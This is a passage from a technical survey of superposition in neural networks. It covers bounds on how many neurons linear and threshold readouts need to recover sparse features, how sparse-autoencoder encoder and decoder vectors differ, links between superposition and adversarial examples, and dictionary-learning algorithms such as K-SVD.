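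A full connection would have to predict the position of the training boundary, including its constant, from the recovery error of the decoder that the network actually uses. It should also hold when the distribution of feature values changes, and predict how quickly the boundary sharpens as m grows. Guo and colleagues do part of this for independent features. Their approximation predicts the boundary, and the critical widths for different k̄ nearly coincide once divided by k̄ ln(m/k̄). They also cite an experiment on narrow networks trained to imitate a language model, in which the error stopped improving below a width that followed the same formula. But for a language model, m and k̄ are estimates, so agreement with the formula is weaker evidence than in a toy model whose features are known.

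## What one linear readout can guarantee for every input

A neuron in the next layer cannot run basis pursuit, because it computes only one weighted sum of the activations, with the same weights for every input.

Garg and colleagues therefore split the linear representation hypothesis into two claims. Linear representation is the additive model, h = Wx. Linear accessibility means that each feature also has a probe vector vᵢ whose inner product with h is close to xᵢ. Changing a model's behaviour by adding a feature direction to its activations relies on linear representation, while detecting a feature with a linear probe relies on linear accessibility. Researchers have often treated the two claims as equivalent.

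Accessibility means that any neuron in the next layer could read any feature. It does not mean that the layer reads every feature. A layer with 10,000 neurons computes only 10,000 weighted sums, far fewer than the number of features that superposition might store.

### Reading every feature with random directions

The probe vectors form the columns of a d-by-m matrix V. The matrix C = VᵀW then lists how strongly each probe responds to each feature, with ⟨vᵢ, wⱼ⟩ in row i and column j. Garg and colleagues ask how many neurons d are needed for some W and V to satisfy

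|(Cx)ᵢ − xᵢ| < ε

for every feature i and every k-sparse x with values between −1 and 1. An error limit of 1/2 is just enough to tell whether an on–off feature is active.

For the upper bound, they use the same vectors as feature directions and probes, with random entries of ±1/√d. If no two directions overlap by μ or more, the interference from k active features is below kμ, so choosing μ = ε/k keeps the error below ε. Fitting m random directions with that overlap takes about 4 ln(m)/μ² neurons, so

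d = 4k² ln(m)/ε²

neurons are enough. For fixed k and ε, the number of readable features still grows exponentially with d, but the exponent shrinks as 1/k². With 12,288 neurons and an error limit of 1/2, random directions (after discarding those that overlap too much) provide 10²⁶ features at k = 5 and 1.2 million at k = 10. At k = 20 they provide about a dozen, and the perpendicular neuron axes would be a better choice.

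### Why the cost is almost quadratic

Garg and colleagues prove that every choice of W and V needs at least a constant times (k²/ln k) ln(m/k) neurons, where the constant depends on ε, so the upper bound does not just reflect a poor choice of vectors.

Suppose W and V meet the error limit. Activating feature i alone at strength 1 shows that the i-th diagonal entry of C is within ε of 1. Activating k other features at strength 1 shows that the sum of their k entries in row i has absolute value less than ε. The proof derives a contradiction by finding a row with at least 2k off-diagonal entries larger than ε/k in absolute value.

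C is a product of matrices with d rows, so its rank is at most d. By Alon's rank bound, a low-rank matrix with large diagonal entries must have a large off-diagonal entry. Applied to C as a whole, the bound guarantees only one such entry. A single entry slightly above ε/k does not violate the readout's guarantee, and an entry above ε would give a lower bound on d that grows with ln m but not with k.

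Garg and colleagues instead apply the rank bound to every group of r = m/(4k + 1) features. The rows and columns of C that belong to a group form a smaller matrix, whose rank is also at most d. If d is below a constant times k² ln(r)/ln(k), every group contains a pair of features i and j for which |⟨vᵢ, wⱼ⟩| or |⟨vⱼ, wᵢ⟩| exceeds ε/k.

Turán's theorem, a result about networks of points and links, shows that these scattered pairs must badly affect at least one feature. We link two features if they form such a pair, so every group of r features contains at least one link. By the theorem, the fewest links are needed when the features are divided into r − 1 clusters of nearly equal size, with all the features linked within each cluster. The clusters have about 4k + 1 members, so a feature has at least 4k links on average. Each link guarantees a large entry in only one of its two features' rows,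 so the rows average at least 2k large entries, and some row must have at least that many.

Of 2k entries, at least k have the same sign. Activating the k corresponding features at strength 1, with feature i inactive, produces interference greater than k × ε/k = ε, which exceeds the error limit. Choosing entries with the same sign is necessary only if features cannot be negative. Otherwise, we could choose the signs of the active values to make the interference add up.

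For a million features and k = 10, the groups have about 24,390 members. If every group contains a link, there are at least 20 million links, and some feature has at least 20 strong interferers, ten of which shift its reading in the same direction.

Malykhin (2024) describes a similar use of Turán's theorem in *On the structure of low-rank matrices that approximate the identity matrix*, and also proves that interference must be spread over many pairs when a layer is very narrow. If every entry of C is within 1/3 of its ideal value and d is at most a fixed multiple of ln m, then a fixed fraction of the entries are at least of order 1/√d.

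### Numbers for 10 and 50 active features

The lower bound does not give a specific number of neurons because Alon's theorem contains an unspecified constant. Alon says in *Perturbed identity matrices have high rank* that a better choice of polynomial in the proof would improve the estimate roughly fourfold. The theorem of Garg and colleagues also requires ε to exceed k^(3/2)√(5/m). At ε = 1/2, this requires more than 20,000 features for k = 10 and more than 2.5 million for k = 50. Shi and colleagues state the result only for k up to the order of ln m.

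A simpler argument gives explicit numbers. Activate feature i together with k − 1 others, choosing the signs so that all the errors add up. The error limit then implies that, once row i has been divided by its diagonal entry, its k − 1 largest off-diagonal entries sum to less than ε in absolute value. The smallest of these, and every entry smaller still, must be below ε/(k − 1). The squares of all the entries in the row therefore sum to at most 1 + ε² + mε²/(k − 1)². Alon notes that the rank of a symmetric matrix is at least the square of the sum of its diagonal entries divided by the sum of the squares of all its entries. The same is true without symmetry, so

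d ≥ m/(1 + ε² + mε²/(k − 1)²).

For large m, this bound is close to (k − 1)²/ε². It lacks the logarithm in the theorem of Garg and colleagues, so it levels off as m increases, but it has no unknown constant.

Directions from Kerdock codes come close to this limit. When d is a power of 4, the codes give about d²/2 directions with overlaps of at most 1/√d, so the error is at most k/√d. The table compares the bounds for a million features.

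| Active features k | Error limit ε | Neurons required, at least | Enough with Kerdock directions | Enough with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 324 | 2,048 | 22,000 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 9,490 | 16,384 | 553,000 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 8,034 | 16,384 | 553,000 |
| 50 | 0.1 | 193,000 | 262,144 | More than one per feature |

For a sparse decoder, k ln(m/k) is 115 for k = 10 active features and 495 for k = 50, though these figures also leave out a constant. Donoho and Tanner's formula for large systems suggests that basis pursuit needs roughly 400 neurons for k = 10 and 1,600 for k = 50 to recover every input exactly. By these estimates, the explicit bound is enough to show that a linear readout needs more neurons than basis pursuit for k = 50 at both error limits, and for k = 10 at a limit of 0.1 but not 0.5.

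At a fixed width of 12,288 neurons, with a million features and an error limit of 0.5, no linear readout can handle every input with more than 56 active features. Kerdock directions achieve 31, while basis pursuit can handle up to about 590.

Kerdock directions also help explain the factor ln k that separates the upper and lower bounds of Garg and colleagues. When m is close to k⁴, ln(m/k) is about 3 ln k, so the lower bound has order k², and Kerdock directions achieve this. The factor therefore cannot be removed for every m. Alon describes the corresponding question for very large matrices as the main open problem about the rank bound. *New Hardness Results for Low-Rank Matrix Completion* (2025) still quotes the bound with the logarithmic factor and an unspecified constant.

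### Weakly active features remove the advantage of sparse decoders

Nelson, Nguyễn and Woodruff (2012), in *On Deterministic Sketching and Streaming for Sparse Recovery and Norm Estimation*, had already analysed the readout that uses each feature direction as its own probe. They showed that the error in one feature is at most μ times the sum of the absolute values of the other features, so x does not have to be exactly sparse. In the earlier example with 100 features at 1 and 10,000 at 0.001, the weak features raise this bound by only about 10 per cent.

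A sparse decoder cannot do much better if inputs are limited only in this total. When the absolute values can add up to k in any way, every decoder needs on the order of k²/ε² neurons, provided m is much larger than k²/ε². Nelson and colleagues trace this bound to an argument by Gluskin.

The reason is that many small feature values can cancel the effect of a large one on the activations. Let P be the m-by-m matrix that projects onto the solutions of Wz = 0. Its diagonal entries average at least 1 − d/m, so some column z of P has a diagonal entry zᵢ at least that large. Because P is a projection, the other entries of z have squares that sum to at most d/m and absolute values that sum to at most √d. With a million features in 12,288 neurons, some feature can have a value of 0.988 without affecting the activations, because the other features cancel it with values that average about 0.0001 in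 size. Since z, −z and zero all produce the same activations, a decoder cannot distinguish them. If z is scaled so that its absolute values sum to k, the large entry becomes about k/√d, which must be below ε.

Basis pursuit's advantage over a linear readout therefore depends on inactive features being very close to zero. Nobody knows the true feature values in a large model, so it is unclear how much of this advantage would remain there.

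### Feature directions can all be nearly parallel

The readings depend on C and not on the Gram matrix, so the feature directions do not have to be nearly perpendicular to one another. Each probe only has to be nearly perpendicular to the directions of the other features.

Garg and colleagues demonstrate this with an extreme construction. A slightly simplified version starts with nearly perpendicular unit vectors c₁, …, cₘ and adds two neurons. Each feature direction wᵢ is cᵢ followed by (3, 0), and each probe vᵢ is cᵢ followed by (0, 3). The extra entries add zero to the inner product of a probe and a feature direction, so ⟨vᵢ, wⱼ⟩ = ⟨cᵢ, cⱼ⟩ and the readings are as accurate as before. Yet any two feature directions now have a cosine similarity of about 0.9, as do any two probes. A feature's own direction and probe have a cosine similarity of 0.1, so they are about 84 degrees apart.

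This dictionary's coherence is far above 1/√2, so it violates the restricted isometry condition for basis pursuit. A linear readout still works for every k-sparse input. High overlap between feature directions therefore does not show that the features are hard to read.

The directions and probes in this construction have length √10, and shrinking the directions to length 1 would require probes of length 10. Long probes amplify any noise in the activations, which is a disadvantage of using this arrangement in a network.

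If all the probes and feature directions have length 1, the error limit sets a minimum angle between any two feature directions. With an error limit of 0.1, a probe must have an inner product of at least 0.9 with its own feature direction, so the two are at most 26 degrees apart. Its inner product with any other feature direction is at most 0.1, which puts them at least 84 degrees apart. Any two feature directions must therefore be at least 58 degrees apart. At an error limit of 0.01, this minimum rises to 81 degrees. Garg and colleagues prove a general version for vectors of bounded length, in which the restrictions weaken as the permitted length grows.

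### Which autoencoder weights are the feature?

A sparse autoencoder learns two vectors for each feature. The encoder uses one to calculate the feature's value from the activations, and the decoder uses the other to rebuild the activations from the feature values. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) follows a common convention in calling the decoder vector the feature direction, and describes the encoder weights as separating the features that superposition has mixed.

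The two vectors can differ considerably. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) measured their cosine similarity in autoencoders trained on two language models. For Google's Gemma-2-9B, it averaged about 0.8 across layers but only about 0.55 in early ones. For Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, it was much lower throughout.

Garg and colleagues argue that neither vector is the only "true" one. In their framework, the decoder vector corresponds to the feature direction and should be used to add a feature to the activations. The encoder vector corresponds to the probe and should be used to detect the feature.

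A feature's direction and its probe can differ even in ordinary geometry. If two feature directions are 60 degrees apart in a plane, the probe that removes all interference is 30 degrees from its feature's direction, a cosine similarity of 0.87. The measured differences could also come partly from how the autoencoder was trained, because its weights only estimate whatever directions and probes the model uses.

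### A bias and an activation function do not remove the cost

Real neurons also add a constant, called a bias, to the weighted sum and apply a function such as ReLU. Garg and colleagues show that the bias and function do not substantially reduce the number of neurons needed in the worst case. They consider on–off features and count a feature as active when its reading exceeds a threshold, which may differ between features. Getting every k-sparse input right still requires at least a constant times (k²/ln k) ln(m/k) neurons, for k below √m.

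The proof again uses the rank bound and Turán's theorem to find a feature with many strong interferers. We scale its probe to read 1 when the feature is active alone, and suppose that k − 1 interferers with the same sign each contribute more than 1/(k − 1) in size. If their contributions are positive, activating them without the feature gives a reading above 1, so any threshold low enough to detect the feature alone produces a false positive. If their contributions are negative, activating them together with the feature gives a reading below 0, the reading for an empty input, so any threshold high enough to avoid a false positive on an empty input misses the feature.

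Adding a bias and then applying any increasing function does not change the order of the readings, so it cannot separate active from inactive cases whose readings overlap.

Vompa concludes that the single-step encoders of standard sparse autoencoders face the same limit as linear readouts. The limit does not extend to decoders with several nonlinear layers, though Garg and colleagues leave open how much even a two-layer network would gain. The limit comes from inputs chosen to activate together the features that interfere most with a given one. Vompa proves that a number of neurons proportional to k ln m is enough with high probability when the directions are random and the active features are chosen independently of them.

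## Reading features with a threshold on typical inputs

Most inputs cause far less interference than the worst-case inputs that make a linear readout need so many neurons. If the active features have no special relationship to the feature being read, their interference mostly cancels, and a simple threshold can separate active from inactive features with far fewer neurons.

### Why interference usually cancels

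Suppose that the directions are random unit vectors, that k features are active at strength 1, and that we read an inactive feature by taking the inner product of its direction with h, the sum of the active directions. The active directions are nearly perpendicular, so h has a length of about √k. The inactive feature's direction is independent of h, and the inner product of a random unit vector with any fixed unit vector typically has a magnitude of about 1/√d. The false reading therefore has a typical magnitude of about √(k/d).

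The interference is the random walk described earlier, with k steps of about 1/√d, so its typical size is √(k/d). If all the signs agreed, the total would be k/√d, which is √k times larger. With 100 active features in 12,288 neurons, the typical interference is 0.09, but it would be 0.90 if the signs matched. The signs come from the overlaps between feature directions, so they can be random even when all the feature values are positive.

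### Vompa's bound for a fixed input

Vompa turns this estimate into a guarantee for all m readings at once. It first fixes the active features and their values, each between −1 and 1, and then draws the m directions independently and uniformly from the unit sphere.

Let U be the inner product of two of these directions. Its odd powers average zero by symmetry, and the average of U²ʳ is

1·3·…·(2r − 1) / (d(d + 2)…(d + 2r − 2)).

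This is at most the matching average for a normal number with variance 1/d, so the average of exp(tU) is at most exp(t²/(2d)). The interference on feature i is a sum of at most k such terms, each multiplied by a value no larger than 1 in size. For a given wᵢ the terms are independent, so the average of exp(t × interference) is at most exp(kt²/(2d)). As in the coin-flip argument for random directions, the chance that the interference reaches ε is then at most exp(kt²/(2d) − tε), which is smallest at t = dε/k. Allowing for both signs doubles the bound:

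P(|interference| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−dε²/(2k)).

By the union bound, the chance that any of the m readings is off by ε or more is at most 2m exp(−dε²/(2k)). This is no more than δ if

d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ).

For a million on–off features, an error limit of 1/2 and a 1 per cent chance of failure, the bound gives about 153 neurons per active feature. Fifty active features therefore need 7,650 neurons, whereas random directions need 553,000 to guarantee the same accuracy on every input. Reading values accurately takes many more neurons than telling whether features are on or off. With 12,288 neurons, the bound allows 80 active features at an error limit of 1/2 but only three at 0.1. Detecting weakly active features also takes more neurons, because the errors must be smaller. A feature with value 0.1 requires errors below 0.05, which takes 100 times as many neurons as an error limit of 1/2.

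Vompa's full theorem also allows for noise in the activations by reserving part of the error limit for it. Reserving half quadruples the number of neurons required. Splitting the limit this way is cautious, because independent noise and interference rarely reach their limits together.

This result treats the dictionary as random. The bound covers any input chosen before the dictionary, but a network has one dictionary and many inputs. If the inputs come from a distribution that is independent of the dictionary, the average failure rate is still at most δ. With δ = 0.0001, at least 99 per cent of dictionaries therefore work on at least 99 per cent of inputs. Training breaks this independence because it fits the directions to the data.

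Vompa ran simulations with 64 to 512 neurons, 512 to 4,096 features and 2 to 24 active features, using 40,000 trials per setting, and compared the observed failure rate with a normal approximation to the interference rather than with the bound. The approximation becomes accurate as failures become rare, although the comparison stops at a failure rate of 0.25 per cent because Vompa required at least 100 failures. For 4,096 features and a 1 per cent chance of failure, the normal approximation gives about 18 per cent fewer neurons than the bound, so the bound only slightly overestimates the number needed.

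### Where to put the threshold

For on–off features, Li, Jiang and colleagues (*The Ball and the Box*, 2026) calculated the exact leading term of the required dimension d. They assumed a dictionary with normally distributed entries and a random set of k active features. With the threshold at 1/2, recovering the whole set goes from almost certain failure to almost certain success at d ≈ 8k ln(m − k). Vompa's bound has the same leading term at ε = 1/2, so its constant cannot be improved for that threshold.

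A higher threshold does better. There are m − k inactive features that could produce a false positive, but only k active ones that could produce a false negative. The largest of the inactive errors is about √(2 ln(m − k)) times the typical interference, and the largest of the active errors is about √(2 ln k) times it. Both have to fit between 0 and 1, the ideal readings for inactive and active features, so

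√(k/d) (√(2 ln k) + √(2 ln(m − k))) < 1.

For 50 active features out of a million, the best threshold is about 0.65, which lowers the number of neurons required from 5,530 to 3,240. With 12,288 neurons, it raises the limit on active features from about 111 to 170. These figures are leading-order approximations for large systems. With the finite-size correction that Li and colleagues use in their simulations, the limits of 111 and 170 become about 136 and 225.

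### What the negative bias does

A network can apply such a threshold with a bias and a ReLU. Ivanitskiy and colleagues ask when

ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

has exactly the same support as x, for on–off features. The vector WᵀWx is x plus interference. Without a bias, ReLU would remove the negative interference but let every positive false reading through, however small. A negative bias first lowers all the readings, so that small false ones fall below zero and ReLU removes them. It also lowers the readings of active features, which the network can correct by scaling up its weights and biases.

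For directions of length 1, their bias for feature i is

bᵢ = −1/2 − p Σ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩, summing over all j ≠ i,

where p is the probability that any given feature is active. The first part puts the threshold halfway between 0 and 1, and the second subtracts the average interference. If the directions sum to zero, the overlaps in each row of the Gram matrix sum to −1, and every bias becomes −1/2 + p. This resembles the small, nearly uniform negative biases that toy models learn in training.

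### A fixed dictionary and random inputs

The random-support theorem of Ivanitskiy and colleagues assumes a fixed dictionary and a random input. Each feature is active independently with probability p = k/m, where k is the average number of active features. The theorem works best for a tight frame, a dictionary that covers the space evenly. The squared entries in each row of a tight frame's Gram matrix sum to m/d, so the variance of the interference is at most p × m/d = k/d, as it was for random directions.

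Applying Bernstein's inequality, a relative of Hoeffding's that makes use of the variance, and then a union bound gives the correct support with probability at least 1 − δ if

k ≤ d(1/(8 ln(2m/δ)) − μ/6).

If the coherence μ is far below 1/ln m, the number of active features can therefore be of order d/ln m. Also keeping every value within a tolerance η multiplies the first term by η² and the second by η.

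Random directions can fail the coherence condition at realistic sizes. For a million features and δ = 0.01, the coherence μ must be below 0.039. A million random directions in 12,288 neurons have a coherence of about 0.063, so the theorem does not apply to them, although Vompa's bound covers 80 active features. With about a million Kerdock directions, whose overlaps are at most 1/64, the theorem allows an average of 48 active features.

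This use of random supports has a precedent in compressed sensing. *Why Gabor Frames?* (2010) analysed one-step thresholding, which compares each reading with a threshold, for arbitrary dictionaries. The analysis used the average coherence, which is found by averaging each direction's signed overlaps with all the others and taking the largest absolute value. Mixon (2012) explains in *Sparse Signal Processing with Frame Theory* that interference from a random support usually stays close to its expected value, which the average coherence controls. *Two are better than one* (Bajwa, Calderbank and Mixon, 2011) describes guarantees of this kind for most supports and arbitrary nonzero values, so the feature values need not be random.

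### A worst-case test that is easy to compute

Ivanitskiy and colleagues also give an exact condition for the support to be correct on every on–off input with at most k active features. When feature i is inactive, the highest reading it can have is the sum of the k largest positive overlaps in its row of the Gram matrix. When it is active, k − 1 other features can lower its reading, at worst by the total size of the k − 1 most negative overlaps. A suitable threshold exists exactly when

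(sum of the k largest positive overlaps) + (total size of the k − 1 most negative overlaps) < 1.

If this holds for every row, some bias works for every input. We can check the condition by sorting each row, which is far easier than verifying restricted isometry. If no overlap exceeds μ, the condition holds whenever (2k − 1)μ < 1. This rearranges to k < (1 + 1/μ)/2, the coherence condition that guarantees basis pursuit succeeds.

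For dictionaries with normally distributed entries, the largest k that passes the test is at least of order √(d/ln m) and at most of order √d, with probability at least 90 per cent. The constants leave a wide gap between these bounds, which are 4 and 372 for a million features in 12,288 neurons. The largest overlaps expected in each row suggest that the actual limit is about a dozen.

For equiangular tight frames with more than d + 1 directions, the limit is exactly ⌊⌈1/μ⌉/2⌋. When m is much larger than d, μ is close to 1/√d, so the limit is about √d/2. The formula divides by two because positive and negative overlaps are fairly balanced in all but at most one row, so an unfavourable input can include enough overlaps of either sign.

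The three colours in the plane are an exception because all their overlaps are −1/2. Inactive colours never have positive readings, so a threshold of zero identifies any one or two fully active colours.

### Fifty directions in 25 dimensions

Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate the model with an equiangular tight frame of 50 directions in 25 dimensions. The Welch bound gives overlaps of size √(25/(25 × 49)) = 1/7. Half of 7 rounds down to 3, so the formula's guarantee covers up to three active features.

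With three features active, an inactive feature reads at most 3/7 and an active one at least 1 − 2/7 = 5/7, so any threshold between 3/7 and 5/7 works. With four active, an inactive feature can read 4/7 if all four overlaps are positive. An active feature can also read 4/7 if its three overlaps with the others are negative, so no threshold can separate the two cases.

Their figure nevertheless shows an input with six active features that a threshold of 6/7 recovers correctly. An inactive feature cannot exceed that threshold, because six overlaps of 1/7 add up to 6/7. An active feature exceeds it only if at least three of its five overlaps with the other active features are positive.

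This example shows that inputs beyond the worst-case limit can succeed, but it is unusually favourable. The directions in this frame sum to zero, so each has 21 positive and 28 negative overlaps. If the signs were otherwise independent, only about 2 per cent of inputs with six active features would pass this threshold. The frame is also too small for the random-support theorem to apply, because the theorem's upper limit on k is negative here.

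### Which guarantee matters for a network

The table compares the limits for a million random directions in 12,288 neurons, with on–off features.

| Decoder | Inputs covered | Active features |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold per feature | Every input | Roughly 12 |
| Threshold at 1/2 | Typical, with at most 1 per cent failures | 80 |
| Best common threshold | Typical, leading term | 170 |
| Basis pursuit without negative values | Typical | 1,590 |

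Training reduces average error, so frequent inputs influence a network most. The typical-case limits are therefore the more natural guide to how many features it can use. They also allow a very low failure rate, since reducing δ from 1 per cent to one in a trillion raises Vompa's requirement only 2.2-fold for a million features.

However, typical-case limits assume that how often features are active together is unrelated to how much their directions overlap. In a trained network, the two are often related. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* that small classifiers gave perpendicular directions to inputs that always occurred in pairs, which reduces interference on common inputs. The word autoencoders of Prieto and colleagues instead gave overlapping directions to "December" and "Christmas", which tend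 to occur together. Either arrangement can suit the training data and still fail on a combination that is rare in that data.

Measuring the failure rate directly avoids assuming that the dictionary is random. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) treats its random-support theorem only as an expectation for random dictionaries, and reports the recovery rate observed for the actual dictionary. That rate still depends on the sampled inputs.

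Even a low average error rate doesn't rule out errors on an input chosen by someone who has seen the dictionary. With k = 50 active features out of a million in 12,288 neurons, typical interference is about 0.06. Activating the 50 features that overlap most positively with a given inactive feature produces interference of about 1.9, so that feature reads almost twice as high as it would if it were active alone. Li and colleagues make the general point that interference grows in proportion to k instead of √k when an adversary chooses the input.

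### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input with a small change, often invisible to people, that makes a network give a wrong answer. Elhage and colleagues suggested that such changes might exploit superposition. Slight changes to many features can push one reading in the same direction, so an attacker need not switch any feature fully on. If the feature values change by a vector of length r, a reading can change by up to r times the length of its row in the Gram matrix. For a tight frame this is r√(m/d), compared with r when all the directions are perpendicular. In their toy models, vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per neuron.

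Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the link between superposition and adversarial vulnerability in both directions, using toy models with 100 features and 20 neurons. More superposition generally made the models more vulnerable, and training them on adversarial examples reduced superposition. In the image classifier ResNet18, a strong attack raised the number of active sparse-autoencoder features in the last stage from 126 to 351. But they could not change superposition directly in a real model, and inferred its amount from how well sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations.

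Stevinson and colleagues could predict attacks from the overlaps. In small linear classifiers, the changes that a standard attack algorithm found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the best attack calculated from the overlaps. When the classifiers had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. In image classifiers with ten classes, the overlaps between class directions predicted the side effects of attacks well when the final layer had two dimensions (a correlation of 0.89), but poorly when it had ten (0.16). They conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but has not been shown to be necessary.

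Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found evidence against a simple link between the number of features and robustness. They estimated the effective number of features from sparse-autoencoder activations in several kinds of image classifier. Adversarial training reduced this number by up to 60 per cent on harder tasks but could double it on easy ones. However, the number of features does not measure how their directions overlap, and Gorton and Lewis found that toy models with the same number of features per neuron could differ in robustness. An attacker exploits particular overlaps, so how the overlaps are arranged may matter more than the number of features.

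## Learning the feature directions when they are unknown

The decoding methods described so far all take the dictionary W as an input. With a trained network we can record activation vectors h₁, …, h_N for as many inputs as we like, but we know neither the feature directions nor the feature values. Sparse coding, also known as dictionary learning, estimates both at once. It looks for a dictionary W and k-sparse vectors x₁, …, x_N that minimise the total squared error

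|h₁ − Wx₁|² + … + |h_N − Wx_N|².

The task is to factorise H ≈ WX, where the columns of H are the activation vectors, the columns of W are the feature directions, and the columns of X are sparse vectors of feature values. The number of directions m has to be much smaller than the number of activation vectors N. Otherwise each activation vector could have its own direction, and the fit would be perfect but useless.

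### Edges from natural images

The method comes from neuroscience. Simple cells in the primary visual cortex respond to edges and bars with a particular position, orientation and width. In their 1996 paper *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, Olshausen and Field tested whether a sparse code for natural images would produce similar patterns.

Olshausen and Field cut patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of natural scenes and looked for 192 directions. They minimized the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty, such as ln(1 + x²), on each feature value x. For the same total variance, this penalty is lower when a few values are large than when many are moderate. The algorithm started from random directions and found the best feature values for each patch. After every 100 patches, it shifted the directions slightly to reduce the average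 error. The directions settled after about 400,000 patches.

Most of the learned directions, viewed as images, were short oriented stripes, much like the patterns that simple cells respond to. Principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions of greatest variance, gives patterns that spread across the whole patch. It uses only correlations between pairs of pixels, so it doesn't capture the relationships among many pixels that form an edge.

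Olshausen and Field also built artificial images from components they had chosen, including overlapping ones, and the algorithm recovered them. This result is more relevant to superposition because the correct components were known. The main experiment had fewer directions than pixels, but Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, later studied the case where the directions outnumber the effective dimensions of the data and so have to overlap.

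### Alternating between values and directions

Later algorithms keep the same two-part cycle but take larger steps. With W fixed, a method such as orthogonal matching pursuit finds a k-sparse x for each activation vector. With X fixed, finding the best W is an ordinary least-squares problem. Setting the derivative of the error to zero gives (H − WX)Xᵀ = 0, and therefore

W = HXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹.

The method of optimal directions applies this formula, rescales the directions to length 1 and repeats the cycle. Olshausen and Field's small steps would reach the same W if they continued indefinitely with X fixed.

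Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006), in *K-SVD*, update one direction at a time, together with its feature values. For feature j, the update works as follows:

1. Select the activation vectors whose current code uses feature j.
2. Subtract the contributions of all the other features from them.
3. Find the single direction, and one value per vector, that best fit what remains. The singular value decomposition, a standard matrix factorisation, gives both.
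4. Replace the old direction and values, and move on to the next feature.

Selecting the vectors in step 1 keeps the codes sparse, because a fit to all the vectors would usually make feature j active in all of them. After updating every direction, the algorithm recomputes the codes. Otherwise, no vector could gain an active feature it didn't start with. If k = 1 and every active value must be 1, K-SVD becomes K-means, the standard algorithm for sorting points into clusters.

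Updating a direction never increases the error, but the algorithm may still end at a poor local minimum. Aharon and colleagues therefore replace any direction that is rarely active or nearly duplicates another, using the activation vector that the dictionary currently represents worst. They tested K-SVD on 1,500 artificial vectors, each a noisy combination of three out of 50 random directions in 20 dimensions, and it recovered more of the directions than earlier methods. Schnass, in *On the Identifiability of Overcomplete Dictionaries via the Minimisation Principle Underlying K-SVD*, studied when the true dictionary is a local minimum of the K-SVD objective, which does not guarantee that the algorithm will find it.

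### When the data determine the directions

We cannot determine the directions uniquely, because the activations stay the same if we reorder the features, reverse the sign of a direction and its values, or double a direction and halve its values. Fixing the length of each direction at 1 settles the scale, requiring non-negative values settles the sign, and the order only affects how we label the features.

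The three colours in the plane show that more serious ambiguities are possible. If only one colour is ever present, the points lie along three rays and the directions are obvious. If two colours can be present, in non-negative amounts of any size, someone who knows the directions can still work out the amounts. But someone who doesn't know the directions can't learn them from the set of points, because the mixtures fill the whole plane, and so would mixtures of two colours from any other three directions that don't all lie in one half-plane.

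With more dimensions, we can find the directions from the intersections of planes. Suppose that k = 2 and every set of four directions is linearly independent. Activation vectors with features 1 and 2 active lie in one plane, those with features 1 and 3 active lie in another, and the two planes meet only along the line through w₁. We must first identify the planes, which we can do because three vectors with the same two active features are linearly dependent, while three that don't all have the same active features usually are not.

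The three researchers who developed K-SVD turned this idea into a theorem in *On the uniqueness of overcomplete dictionaries* (2006). The theorem requires every set of 2k directions to be linearly independent, as in compressed sensing, and every possible support to have at least k + 1 activation vectors in general position. Any other dictionary that meets the same conditions must then match the original, apart from the order, sign and scale of its directions. In *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, Hillar and Sommer (2011) showed that the other dictionary only needs to have m directions and describe each vector with at most k of them. Any algorithm that reconstructs suitable data exactly with m directions and k-sparse codes must therefore have found the true features.

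The theorem needs an enormous amount of data. K-SVD's test with 50 directions had 19,600 possible supports, so the theorem would require 78,400 vectors, over 50 times as many as the test used. For a million features with ten active at a time, it would require about 3 × 10⁵⁴ vectors. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, proved that some or all of the directions can be recovered from noisy data even when only a polynomial number of supports appear. Their results also cover cases where the assumed number of features is too large.

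Hillar and Sommer describe an experiment that resembles the situation in a network. Random projection halved the dimension of natural image patches, and sparse coding then learned directions from the compressed data. The directions looked like noise, but correlating the learned feature values with the original patches recovered the oriented stripes. Researchers similarly interpret a feature in a language model by looking at the texts that activate it, because the direction itself is only a list of numbers.

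### Algorithms with guarantees

Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012) showed in *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* that far less data can be enough when m = d and W is invertible. Each row of X lists one feature's values across all the inputs. The rows of H are linear combinations of these rows and span the same space. If features are active at random, two rows of X have mostly different nonzero positions, so combining them gives a vector with more nonzero entries than either. The rows of X are therefore the sparsest vectors in the space. On the order of d ln d inputs are enough for this argument, and roughly that many can be necessary for every feature to appear at least once.

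Their algorithm uses linear programming to search for the sparse rows. It minimises the sum of the absolute values of the entries of vᵀH over all vectors v with ⟨v, r⟩ = 1, where r is the sum of two activation vectors. A feature that is active in both tends to have the largest value in r, and the minimisation tends to recover that feature's row. The proof requires r to have at most about d/k active features. Since r has up to 2k, this limits k to the order of √d. With more than about √(d ln d) active features, algorithms of this type fail with high probability.

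But a dictionary with m = d involves no superposition. *New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries* (Arora, Ge and Moitra, 2013) gave the first polynomial-time algorithm with a guarantee for m greater than d. K-SVD needs good directions to find the active features and good codes to improve the directions. The 2013 algorithm avoids this circularity by first finding which inputs share a feature.

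The inner product of two activation vectors is the sum of xᵢx′ⱼ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ over the features i active in the first and j active in the second. If the two inputs share no active feature, every term contains a small overlap, and random signs keep the sum small. A shared feature adds a term of size about 1. The algorithm links pairs of inputs whose inner product is large, then searches for groups of heavily linked inputs. Each group corresponds to one feature, and an input belongs to one group for each of its active features. Within the group for feature i, the activations vary most along wᵢ, so their main direction of variation gives a first estimate of wᵢ. A version of alternating minimisation then refines the estimate.

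The table leaves out constants, which are mostly unknown.

| Result | Dictionary | Active features | Inputs that are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
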